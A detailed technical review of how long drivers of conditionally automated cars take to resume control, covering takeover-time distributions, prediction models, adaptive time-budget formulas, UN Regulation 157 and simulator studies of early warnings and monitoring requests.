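If the car allows 5.1 seconds, 99 in 100 attentive drivers have enough time to take over. If an engineer sets the time for distracted drivers by adding the 1.2-second difference between the two groups' mean takeover times, the resulting 6.3 seconds would be too short for about 7 per cent of them. The car would have to allow 9.6 seconds to give 99 in 100 distracted drivers enough time.

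The assumed spreads are realistic. Ten studies in Zhang's collection reported only a median. Zhang and colleagues estimated the mean for these by multiplying the median by 1.123, a factor they took from 14 studies that reported both. In a lognormal distribution, that factor corresponds to a σ of about 0.48. The team also found that conditions with slower averages had wider spreads, as in the table.

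The slowest takeover times depend heavily on σ. If distracted drivers had a σ of 0.4 instead of 0.5, their 99th percentile would fall from 9.6 to 7.6 seconds, while their mean would barely change. Detecting such a difference takes a lot of data. The experiment behind Liang's models had 479 takeovers, so only about five were in the slowest 1 per cent.

### What prediction models use and how far they miss

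One approach is to predict how ready the driver is instead of how many seconds they will need. Deo and Trivedi, as summarised in *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021), asked people to watch video from inside the car and rate how ready the driver was to take over. They trained a neural network to reproduce the ratings from the driver's gaze, hands, posture and feet. Its estimates differed from the ratings by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale.

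A readiness rating is practical because cameras can supply the inputs continuously and researchers can collect ratings without forcing a takeover each time. But the network learns observers' judgments of readiness, and observers cannot see whether a driver's mind is wandering. The car would also still have to convert a rating, such as three out of five, into the number of seconds the driver needs to take over.

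Rangesh and colleagues, from the same research group, developed a network that continuously predicted takeover time while drivers did various other tasks, according to *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). The network worked with three observable intervals: the time to eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and foot on the pedal. Tracking hands and feet as well as gaze is useful because a driver who looks up while holding a laptop is not ready to steer.

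DeepTake, a system built by Pakdamanian and colleagues, uses more kinds of data: eye movements, heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating), and data on the vehicle and the driver's other task. Drivers also fill in a survey on their stress and workload. The system uses data from the ten seconds before the request to predict whether the driver will respond, how quickly and how well. In a simulator, its predictions were correct in 96 per cent of cases for whether the driver responded, 93 per cent for speed and 83 per cent for quality.

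The 93 per cent refers to three broad classes of takeover time: under three seconds, three to seven, and over seven. At 120 km/h, a car travels 133 metres further in seven seconds than in three, so it would have to allow the full seven seconds for any driver in the middle class. The slowest class has no upper limit to plan for.

A program can also be accurate overall and still fail to predict slow takeovers. In the lognormal example, only 4.5 per cent of distracted drivers take more than seven seconds. A program that never predicted a slow takeover would be right about the other 95.5 per cent but wrong about the drivers who most need the forecast. An engineer judging such a system would need to know how many of the slow takeovers it predicted.

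Skin conductance also did well in the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), in which 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. It predicted their takeover performance best, followed by heart rate. A cabin camera cannot measure skin conductance, but a smartwatch might. A car that relied on skin conductance would need a fallback for drivers without a smartwatch.

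The models in the AAA Foundation's study worked best with data from the last 9 to 14 seconds before the takeover. DeepTake's ten-second window falls within this range, and all of these windows are far longer than the two seconds of looking up that reset the Iowa counter.

Other models predict a time in seconds. Liang and colleagues' simulator study cites one that estimated a group's average takeover time from the conditions in published experiments. Its root-mean-square error was 0.81 seconds. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors raise it considerably. Predicting a group average is easier than predicting a single driver's time, because differences between fast and slow drivers average out. Another model used the physical, visual and mental demands of the driver's task. Its predictions were generally too short, which is dangerous because a car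 relying on them could give the driver too little time to take over.

Liang and colleagues tried to predict individual takeovers. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over nine times on a motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. The car requested each takeover seven seconds before it would reach two crashed vehicles, which the driver had to steer around. The researchers varied the traffic and gave drivers memory tasks at three levels of difficulty.

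After each takeover, drivers rated how capable they had felt and how demanding the situation had been. Spare capacity is the first rating minus the second, so it is positive when drivers felt more capable than the situation required. The researchers also asked about 13 traits, including age, experience, trust in automation and driving style. They used CatBoost, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

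The model had an RMSE of 1.30 seconds with the 13 traits alone and 1.22 seconds with spare capacity alone. Adding all 13 traits to spare capacity reduced the error by only 0.002 seconds. Liang and colleagues infer that traits such as trust and anxiety affect takeover time mainly by changing how drivers perceive the situation, which the spare-capacity rating already reflects.

This finding is good for privacy, since a car would gain little from a detailed profile of its driver. However, the model predicts takeover time poorly. Spare capacity explained about 13 per cent of the variation between takeovers. That implies that always guessing the overall average would give an RMSE of about 1.3 seconds, so knowing a driver's spare capacity reduced the error by roughly a tenth of a second.

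Liang and colleagues also report a much closer fit:

average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

The formula predicts a takeover time of about 4.0 seconds for a spare capacity of −3 and 2.0 seconds for +3, and it explains 96 per cent of the variation. But the researchers sorted the takeovers into eight bands of spare capacity and fitted the formula to the band averages, so it describes differences between groups and is little help in predicting how long an individual driver will take. It also suggests that mental load alone has a small effect. Going from the easiest to the hardest memory task lowered drivers' spare capacity by about 0.4 points, which adds 0.13 seconds to the predicted time.

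Spare capacity has another drawback as a predictor. Drivers rated it after the takeover, when they already knew how it had gone, but a car would need the rating beforehand. Liang and colleagues could partly estimate it from traffic density, the memory task and the 13 traits, but these explained only 39 per cent of its variation. A car that used this estimate to predict takeover time would add the estimate's error to the already large error of the prediction.

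Liang's dissertation tests whether eye tracking improves the prediction, using a related method, XGBoost, on 466 takeovers from the same experiment. The RMSE was 1.31 seconds with driver traits alone and 1.12 seconds with every input, including eye tracking. But the gaze measures of spare capacity, such as how soon drivers checked their mirrors, cover the period after the takeover request, so they could help a car detect that a takeover is going badly but not decide when to request one.

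Even with an RMSE of 1.12 seconds, some predictions will be far off. If the errors followed a bell curve, one takeover in a hundred would last at least 2.6 seconds longer than predicted. With skewed times, the slowest takeovers would probably exceed the prediction by more. The researchers also dropped 16 of the original 513 takeovers because drivers acted before the request or forgot to press the button that activated manual control. Excluding them makes the timing data cleaner, but a real car has to handle drivers who forget the button.

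### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, whether or not that input is appropriate. A driver can therefore take over within a second by braking hard with a lorry behind. Liang notes that a quick takeover may come from abrupt braking, which also puts pressure on the vehicles behind.

Studies disagree on whether slower takeovers are worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies in which longer time budgets led to slower but better takeovers. Other researchers have linked slow takeovers to rougher steering, and one study cited by Pakdamanian and colleagues found that speed and quality were independent. These results can be compatible, because drivers with more time can use some of it to look around, but if two drivers both have seven seconds, the slower one has less time left for the manoeuvre.

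Liang's dissertation separates the causes of takeover speed and quality by adding two sets of inputs to models based on driver traits. The first set measures situation awareness, the driver's grasp of the surrounding traffic and what will happen next, using ratings and gaze in the 30 seconds before the request. The second set measures spare capacity. The table shows how much each set changed the model's RMSE, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

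| What the model predicts | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | −9.7%* | −1.2% |
| Time to press the manual-control button | −9.2%* | −2.8% |
| Takeover time | −5.6%* | −11.8%* |
| Sharpest steering | −3.4% | −10.0%* |
| Hardest acceleration | −0.7% | −13.9%* |
| Hardest braking | −2.6% | −13.1%* |
| Shortest time to collision | +0.8% | −3.0% |

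Awareness mostly helps to predict reflexes. Drivers who had looked at the road more often before the takeover request looked back at it sooner afterwards. Spare capacity is more useful for predicting how drivers use the controls, and those with little of it steered more sharply and braked harder. Tracking gaze with a camera before the request is therefore more useful for predicting how soon drivers will look up than how smoothly they will change lanes.

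Neither set of inputs improved predictions of the shortest time to collision, the number of seconds before a crash if both vehicles kept their course and speed. This is the table's most direct measure of danger. Spare capacity may therefore be better for predicting how smooth a takeover will be than how close it will come to a crash.

*Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, also found that different factors predicted how quickly and how well drivers took over. In a simulator, 42 drivers each took over 21 times, with ten seconds each time. Drivers with a higher mental workload took longer, while those who trusted the automation more took over better. However, trust is a doubtful signal for a car to rely on. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers with more trust took over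 more slowly and came closer to a collision. Their own participants had never used driver assistance, so their trust had not yet been tested by a mistake by the car.

In Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers on real roads, there were 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average, and a car at 120 km/h covers 40 metres in that time. Some of this delay is unavoidable because brakes take time to stop a gap from closing. The danger can therefore keep growing after the driver's first input, and the takeover buffer has to cover that period too.

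## Setting the time budget for a handover

After predicting how long its driver will need to take over, a car must also set how much time to leave for the manoeuvre that follows. Researchers first looked for one time budget to suit every driver. Some now propose formulas that calculate a new budget for each handover.

### Five seconds against seven

The popularity of the seven-second time budget goes back to a BMW simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back*. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while playing a visual search game. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and needed no supervision. When a vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, the car requested a takeover, five seconds before the crash site for half the drivers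 and seven seconds before it for the rest. Another 17 employees drove the same route manually and got no warning.

The table shows the averages, with takeover times from the later review by Liang and colleagues. Peak acceleration covers braking and swerving together.

| Time budget | Takeover time | Takeover buffer | Peak acceleration after automation | Peak acceleration, manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
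| 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

With seven seconds instead of five, drivers reacted 0.8 seconds later and had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. They still braked and swerved about three times as hard as manual drivers, and only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 15 and 13 drivers left after exclusions. Gold and colleagues concluded that automation still impaired drivers at seven seconds. Seven seconds was the better of the two time budgets tested, but the experiment gives little reason to think it is enough.

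### Recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds

Liang and colleagues list the time budgets tested and the one recommended in each of eleven studies, including Gold's. The recommendations range from 5 seconds, in a study that tested 2, 5 and 8 seconds, to 15 seconds, in a study that tested 3, 7, 11 and 15.

In eight of the eleven studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If drivers do better with more time over the whole tested range, the recommendation depends on the longest budget the researchers chose to test. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10, partly because they also wanted an efficient takeover. In another study, older people who were asked how they felt about their takeovers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

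Liang and colleagues subtract takeover times from these recommendations and get an average takeover buffer of 6.00 seconds. Without the study that recommended 15 seconds, the average would be 5.3 seconds.

### Requests that come before the danger is visible

In Gold's experiment, drivers heard the request and saw the crash at the same moment. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) separated the two on a Swedish test track in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*. Participants sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved around a stationary balloon car, revealing it three seconds ahead. The car had requested a takeover 9 seconds before the balloon car for 17 drivers and 18 seconds before it for 16. Another 15 drivers steered by hand while adaptive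 cruise control regulated only their speed and distance to the vehicle in front.

No driver hit the balloon car. Drivers switched the automation off by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel, on average 4.4 seconds after the late request and 5.0 seconds after the early one, so the early group kept nearly all of its nine extra seconds. The early group began steering 3.2 seconds before reaching the balloon car, the cruise-control group 2.8 seconds and the late group 2.5 seconds.

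Part of this advantage came from the road. The balloon car was briefly visible from the crest of a hill about 11 seconds before drivers reached it. Most of the early group were already driving by then, while the late group had not yet received a request. Twelve of the 16 early drivers reported noticing the car before the vehicle ahead swerved, compared with six of the 17 late ones. Pipkorn and colleagues also credit early braking, but they attribute it to the early group in the abstract and mostly to the late group in the results section.

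These experiments also show how much buffer a longer budget buys. Suppose that takeover time rises by k seconds for each extra second of budget. Then:

extra budget needed for one more second of buffer = 1 / (1 − k)

Gold's averages imply a k of 0.40, so the car would have to request the takeover 1.65 seconds earlier to give the driver one more second. A review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite puts k at 0.27, which gives 1.37 seconds. Their own result implies a k of only 0.06, or 1.07 seconds. They suggest that participants in earlier studies could wait until the situation became urgent because any steering or braking ended the automation, whereas their own drivers had to switch it off before they could do anything else.

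The time budget matters most for the slowest drivers, and an average response time doesn't show how long they take. Three of the 16 drivers in the early group took ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two fumbled the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With a nine-second budget, all three would probably have reacted too late or crashed.

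### Where the driver is looking when the request comes

*Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), a University of Iowa study, bears more directly on attention. The researchers put 40 drivers in a simulated traffic jam moving at about 35 km/h and based part of their pay on how well they handled emails on a phone. Each driver took over 12 times because of a stopped vehicle or roadworks ahead. The transition window ran from the first stage of the takeover request until the car would begin braking by itself.

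The window started at 7.5 seconds. It shrank after each success and grew after each failure, in steps that decreased from 1.6 to 0.1 seconds. To succeed, a driver had to start steering or braking at least 4.6 seconds before reaching the obstacle. This threshold came from a separate group who had watched the road throughout.

Most drivers ended with a window between 4 and 5 seconds, and the 85th percentile was about 6.5 seconds. However, the steps could shorten the window by only 3.1 seconds in total, so a driver who never failed would finish at 4.4 seconds. The final windows for the quickest drivers therefore mostly reflect where the procedure stopped.

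Results differed more by where the drivers were looking. Those looking at the road when the obstacle appeared nearly always succeeded, even with the shortest windows. Those looking down at the phone succeeded about half the time overall. They succeeded 82 per cent of the time with windows of 7 to 7.5 seconds, the longest tested, and no more than 65 per cent of the time with any shorter window. The study lengthened the window after a failure and shortened it after a success, so the mix of drivers differs between window lengths.

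A study in real traffic had a similar result. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, reports that drivers' responses were more closely associated with where they were looking at the moment of the request than with practice. All the drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds.

### Formulas for an adaptive budget

An adaptive time budget needs a rule that turns such differences into seconds. Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving*, supplied the starting point:

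driver availability = time budget − time the driver needs for a safe takeover

If availability is negative, the driver cannot take over safely in time, and the car must either request the handover earlier or rely on its own fallback. The formula sets no minimum positive value for availability.

One way to find a minimum is to ask how often drivers crash with a given amount of time left. In 2021, Li, Hou and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which has this general form:

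ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ × remaining time + b₂ × visual distraction + b₃ × repetition

Here p is the probability of a crash, remaining time is the time left in the budget when the driver takes over, and repetition reflects earlier takeovers. The b values are estimated from the data. A designer can fix an acceptable p and solve for the remaining time. A follow-up study by Li, Wang and colleagues accounted for fatigue and traffic and compared remaining times of three, four, five and six seconds. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, four seconds was the shortest that met the researchers' preset collision rate. Their 2025 paper instead describes four seconds as the option drivers liked best. The rule below uses four seconds as a safety minimum, which is the more useful reading, though it is not settled.

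Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, calculate the time budget by adding the time for the manoeuvre to the takeover time. They set their test budgets by rounding average takeover times to whole seconds and adding one or two seconds, depending on the situation. For a stationary car on a motorway at 130 km/h, the budget was six seconds the first time a driver met it and four seconds after that. Other drivers always got seven seconds, which suited two of the three situations tested. Pictures of the hazard on a head-up display made drivers slower to take over, so the budget in a car that shows such pictures has to include the time drivers spend looking at them.

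Their shortest budgets look risky under the illustrative distributions used earlier, in which the median takeover time is 2.0 seconds for attentive drivers and 3.0 seconds for distracted ones. About 4 per cent of the attentive drivers and 28 per cent of the distracted ones would take more than four seconds to touch the controls. The pair's earlier study, *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, tested a seven-second budget in eight scenarios. According to Liang and colleagues, that was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

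Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose the most specific rule:

- if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s
- if it is more than 3 seconds, time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s

The two buffers are what drivers said they wanted, and quick drivers wanted slightly more. The jump between them has an odd effect. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 3.5 gets only 8.8. The slower driver does not catch up until the prediction passes 4.05 seconds. The paper also fits a straight line to the same preferences, which avoids the jump:

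preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

A further proposal dispenses with a prediction model. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, would have the car store past takeovers with details of the driver, the task and the traffic. Before a new handover it finds similar cases and copies the budget from the one that went best. If the new takeover goes badly, the car corrects the stored budget:

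revised budget = copied budget + (observed takeover time − takeover time in the copied case)

The correction keeps the buffer the same and changes only the allowance for takeover time. Copying from the best case is a weakness, because that takeover may have gone well only because the driver happened to react quickly, and the same budget may be too short for the next driver. When no similar case exists, the car falls back on four seconds, which Mostafavi and colleagues call conservative. They have not yet validated the framework.

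### The evidence for a buffer of five to six seconds

The case for a buffer of this length comes from the Delft simulator experiment described earlier, in which every driver had a fixed budget of seven seconds. When Liang and colleagues grouped the takeovers by buffer, satisfaction was highest and perceived risk lowest with five or six seconds left. Drivers also steered less sharply, and their closest approach to the obstacle was longer, although neither measure improved significantly between four and six seconds. Drivers who finished evading less than a second after taking control tended to have rushed or overreacted.

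When the time budget is fixed, the buffer depends only on how quickly the driver takes over. With a budget of seven seconds, a driver who takes over in 1.5 seconds has a buffer of 5.5 seconds, and one who takes four seconds has a buffer of three seconds. Finding that long buffers went with good takeovers is therefore the same as finding that quick drivers did well. They may have done well because they had more time left, or because they were more alert, more skilled or in lighter traffic. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar drivers different budgets.

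The drivers' preferences are better evidence of what is comfortable than of what is safe. After each takeover, drivers moved a slider to show how many seconds more or less they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, although everyone had avoided the crashed vehicles. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as a wish for less stress.

Their rule matched the drivers' preferred budgets with a 13 per cent lower average error than a fixed seven seconds did. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed nine might also have done better, but the paper does not make that comparison. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget. Every scenario ended in a single lane change, which may be why the preferred buffer hardly varied.

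### Why a short estimate does more harm than a long one

If the system underestimates how long the driver needs to take over, less time is left for the manoeuvre. Halving the time for a lane change roughly quadruples the sideways acceleration needed. A 3.5-metre lane change peaks at about 1.4 m/s² over four seconds and about 5.5 m/s² over two, which is hard to hold on a wet road. If the estimate is two seconds too long, the driver has to put the phone down 67 metres sooner at 120 km/h.

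A prediction model that minimises squared error, as most of those described earlier do, treats these two mistakes as equally bad. If a second too little costs u and a second too much costs o, the estimate with the lowest expected cost is a percentile of the driver's takeover time:

best percentile = u / (u + o)

If having one second too few is nine times as bad as having one too many, the time budget should be the 90th percentile of drivers' takeover times. If it is 99 times as bad, the budget should be the 99th percentile. For the distracted drivers in the illustration, these percentiles are 5.7 and 9.6 seconds, so the designer's judgment of how much worse a missing second is can change the budget by almost four seconds.

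### Allowing for slow drivers only once

The table applies the rules to those illustrative distributions. Its last column gives the share of distracted drivers who would have less than four seconds left after taking over.

| Rule | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | Distracted drivers with less than 4 s left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time + 4 s | 6.2 s | 7.4 s | 40% |
| Average + preferred buffer (6.35 or 5.30 s) | 8.5 s | 8.7 s | 18% |
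| 99th percentile, no buffer | 5.1 s | 9.6 s | 10% |
| 99th percentile + 4 s | 9.1 s | 13.6 s | 1% |
| 99th percentile + 5.30 s | 10.4 s | 14.9 s | 0.5% |

With average predictions, the rule from Delft gives both drivers nearly the same time budget. The distracted driver takes 1.2 seconds longer on average, but also gets a smaller buffer, which cancels almost all of that difference.

The last row allows for slow drivers twice, because it adds a full comfort buffer to the 99th percentile takeover time. A buffer added to the average takeover time has to cover prediction errors as well as the manoeuvre. The 99th percentile already allows for nearly all slow takeovers, so a buffer added to it needs to cover only the manoeuvre. With the full buffer, the average distracted driver has 11.5 seconds left after taking over, and such long notice causes other problems.

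A designer could instead keep using the average takeover time and enlarge the buffer. To leave 99 in 100 drivers with at least four seconds, the buffer would have to be 6.9 seconds for attentive drivers and 10.2 seconds for distracted ones. Distracted drivers need a longer buffer to cover prediction errors because their takeover times vary more, even though drivers may prefer much the same buffer whatever they are doing.

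### Handovers the car can time

All these formulas require the car to know about the handover well in advance, as with a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, so they do not cover sudden failures. At 120 km/h, a budget of 13.6 seconds means the car must ask the driver to take over 453 metres ahead. If its sensors first detect a closed lane at 300 metres, the driver has only nine seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest using information from other vehicles, which could extend the range, to ask before the danger appears.

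A review cited in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, found median takeover times 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. Most prediction models were trained on urgent situations, so their estimates will tend to be too short for planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit. Even with more notice, drivers may keep reading. *Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers* points out that drivers who have not fully disengaged from their other task can still be a risk, although a scheduled takeover normally leaves them enough time to prepare.

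### What UN Regulation 157 leaves open

For Level 3 lane keeping, the international rule already sets a floor under the time budget. Before a planned event, the car must leave room for the ten seconds it has to wait for the driver and for the stop that follows. With braking at 4 m/s², the shortest legal notice at a steady speed v, in metres per second, is:

minimum time budget = 10 s + v / 8

This minimum comes to 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h, 14.2 at 120 and 14.5 at 130. At 120 km/h, only the 14.9 seconds in the last row of the table meets it, so the other rules give too little time for a planned exit unless the car slows down first. Mostafavi and colleagues cite the regulation for a minimum transition time of four seconds, but that is its deadline for escalating the request.

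The regulation therefore allows the car to request a handover earlier than the ten-second minimum before a planned event, but not later. The test of driver availability does not change this minimum, which is the same for a driver watching the road and one absorbed in a film.

Ten seconds seems a reasonable allowance for most people. In the illustrative figures, about 1 in 125 distracted drivers would need longer, and nobody in the real-traffic study did. With that allowance, the car would have been permitted to begin stopping before the three slow drivers on the Swedish test track had switched the automation off.

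Level 3 systems available to customers have included Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to take over, the minimum the regulation requires before the car may begin to stop. A manufacturer that wanted to adapt the timing could keep those ten seconds for everyone. If a driver was reading before a planned exit, the car could also send a monitoring request well ahead of the takeover request. The ten-second minimum would still protect a driver who was reading but whom the camera had classed as attentive.

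## Experiments that gave distracted drivers an earlier warning

A car can give every driver the same minimum notice and still send a distracted driver an extra, earlier signal. In 2018, researchers at the University of Iowa tried this with the camera and counter described earlier. Their study still appears to be the closest to a direct comparison of warning times that depend on attention with warning times that don't. Most later experiments adapted something other than the timing.

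### Three groups in the Iowa simulator

Gaspar and colleagues put 24 drivers aged 21 to 45 in the NADS-1, a simulator with a complete car inside a moving dome. Each spent about 40 minutes on a simulated motorway at 105 km/h while automation steered and controlled the speed. To draw the drivers' eyes off the road, the researchers promised extra pay to anyone who answered 100 trivia questions on a tablet, though they ultimately paid everyone the bonus.

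The automation was the same for all three groups of eight, but the warnings differed:

- The baseline group got a takeover request seven seconds before roadworks that closed a lane, whatever they were doing.
- The early-message group got the same request. If the counter classed them as distracted, the dashboard also flashed the words "Look Forward", with a repeated dinging, three seconds before the request and so ten seconds before the roadworks.
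- The reminder group got the standard request too, but the "Look Forward" message could come at any point in the drive. It appeared once a driver had looked away for 30 seconds, and it repeated until they had looked back at the road for several seconds.

Each driver met roadworks twice and a sudden failure twice. In a sudden failure, the automation's steering drifted off course in a curve, then the automation switched off and issued a takeover request at the same moment. A driver who did nothing would have left the lane on the right.

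### What the earlier message changed

At the roadworks, the early-message group tended to put their hands back on the wheel sooner than the baseline group, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.18; the usual threshold for significance is 0.05). The two groups began steering at almost the same time (p = 0.92). In the sudden failures, the early-message group again put their hands back somewhat sooner, but neither that difference (p = 0.09) nor the difference in when the groups began steering (p = 0.16) was significant.

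The result from the sudden failures has little bearing on real cars. The researchers could send a message three seconds before the automation failed because they had scheduled the failure. If a car could predict its own failure, there would be no reason to withhold the warning from attentive drivers.

Gaspar and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect for the roadworks, in which looking up earlier than a certain point brings no further advantage. Seven seconds may already have been enough. Many drivers responded before the takeover request came, especially those in the early-message group. The steering measure may also have hidden a benefit, because drivers had to merge left and one who was ready early might still have waited for a gap.

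Gaspar and colleagues also note that nobody hit the roadworks, and conclude that the request gave even distracted drivers enough time. This is weak evidence, because the car would have pulled over and stopped if the driver had done nothing.

### What the reminders changed

The reminders led drivers to face the road more often, though still less than half the time. During ordinary automated driving, the reminder group faced the centre of the road 35 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in the baseline group (p = 0.02).

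Four times during the drive, the researchers blanked the screens and gave drivers 30 seconds to mark on a form where the surrounding vehicles had been. The reminder group got 80 per cent of the positions right and the baseline group 73 per cent, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.057). Each position was either occupied or empty, so a guess would often have been right. The quizzes may also have given drivers in both groups a reason to watch the traffic, which would have narrowed the gap between them.

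When the automation suddenly failed, reminded drivers tended to put their hands on the wheel and steer sooner, and drifted less from the centre of the lane (p = 0.03). The drift is the most useful of these results because it describes what happened to the car as well as what the driver did.

### How much eight drivers per group can show

Gaspar and colleagues report every comparison as a t-test with 15 degrees of freedom, but two groups of eight drivers give 14 (8 + 8 − 2). The discrepancy barely changes the results, since t has to exceed 2.14 for significance with 14 degrees of freedom and 2.13 with 15. For the time reminded drivers took to return their hands to the wheel, however, the paper gives t = 2.06 and p = 0.05. That t is below both thresholds, and the p-value should be nearer 0.06.

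The t values also show how large the differences were. With eight drivers in each group, the gap between two groups in standard deviations is:

d = t × √(1/8 + 1/8) = t / 2

The table applies this to the reported values. A positive number means that the group did better than the baseline group.

| Measure | Reminders, sudden failure | Early message, sudden failure | Early message, roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
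| Hands back on the wheel | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| First steering | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Furthest drift from lane centre | 1.18 | Not reported | Not reported |

Gaspar and colleagues describe strong support for the reminders and limited evidence for the earlier message. In the sudden failures, though, the two did almost equally well at getting drivers' hands back on the wheel, and the paper does not compare those two groups directly. It also gives no roadworks results for the reminder group, so the experiment does not show whether reminders would have worked better than the earlier message at a planned handover.

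Experiments with groups this small can reliably detect only very large effects. With two groups of eight, a difference must be about 1.5 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. In an experiment described earlier, the takeover times of drivers who were reading had a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds. With a similar spread here, the early message would have had to make drivers steer roughly 2.7 seconds sooner, nearly all of the three seconds it offered. Drivers whom the counter classed as attentive got no early message, which would have reduced any average benefit.

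The reminder results are also fragile. Three of the six comparisons between the reminder and baseline groups pass the usual significance threshold, but none does if the threshold is divided by six to account for the number of tests. Although this correction is strict for such closely related measures, it suggests treating the results as no more than promising.

### Asking the driver to watch the road

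A monitoring request asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover may follow, while the car keeps driving. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared a car that sent monitoring requests with one that sent only takeover requests. They recruited 41 people and analysed the driving of 38, each of whom drove both versions in a simulator in Munich while playing Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet.

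The car drove through a town at 50 km/h. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, a gong sounded and a voice said "Please monitor". If pedestrians stepped out, the takeover request followed five seconds before the crossing. If nobody did, the car drove on and the driver could return to the game. The other version gave only the five-second takeover request. Every driver got the monitoring request at every crossing, because it depended on the place and not on the driver.

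| Average result when pedestrians crossed | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Hands on the wheel | 0.38 s before the request | 2.64 s after it |
| First braking | 1.86 s after the request | 2.30 s after it |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

As in Iowa, the early signal had a much larger effect on when drivers put their hands on the wheel than on how they used the controls. Hands reached the wheel three seconds earlier, but braking started only 0.44 seconds earlier, or about six metres at that speed. Lu and colleagues argue that this is still useful, because braking for an extra 0.44 seconds at 8 m/s² reduces impact speed by another 13 km/h.

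The drivers accepted the interruptions well. They reported a lower workload with the monitoring request, and 31 of the 38 preferred it. Only one driver braked needlessly in 114 approaches to an empty crossing, and drivers spent just as much of the time between crossings on their games. But the drives lasted about 14 minutes, and Lu and colleagues warn that people might start ignoring the request over months of real use. Other researchers they cite have found this "cry wolf" effect when nothing happens after many of the warnings, and in this experiment nothing happened at three of every five crossings.

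One version gave drivers 12 seconds' notice that something might happen and the other gave five, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a gentler signal from that of an earlier one. A third version with a takeover request 12 seconds ahead would have helped, but drivers would have had to take over at every crossing, even empty ones.

### Watching the road without acting

Lu and colleagues added a final drive to find out whether drivers would act without a takeover request. The monitoring request came as usual, two pedestrians stepped out, and the car did nothing more. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though they had their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request.

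The rest took 2.37 seconds to brake, compared with 1.82 seconds in the second pedestrian event of the earlier drive, and their shortest time to collision fell from 2.91 to 1.98 seconds. All the drivers had read beforehand that the car would request a takeover only if it detected the event. But the car had requested a takeover for every pedestrian they had met until then, and Lu and colleagues suspect the drivers had learned to respond to the request instead of the pedestrian.

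A cabin camera would have classed the three drivers who hit the pedestrians as attentive, so a car that shortened the margin for attentive drivers would have given those drivers less time.

### How early the first signal should come

The message in Iowa came three seconds before the takeover request, which may be too late. In Munich, drivers took 1.85 seconds on average to look up after the monitoring request, and the slowest took 3.84 seconds. That driver would still have been looking down if a takeover request had come three seconds after the monitoring request.

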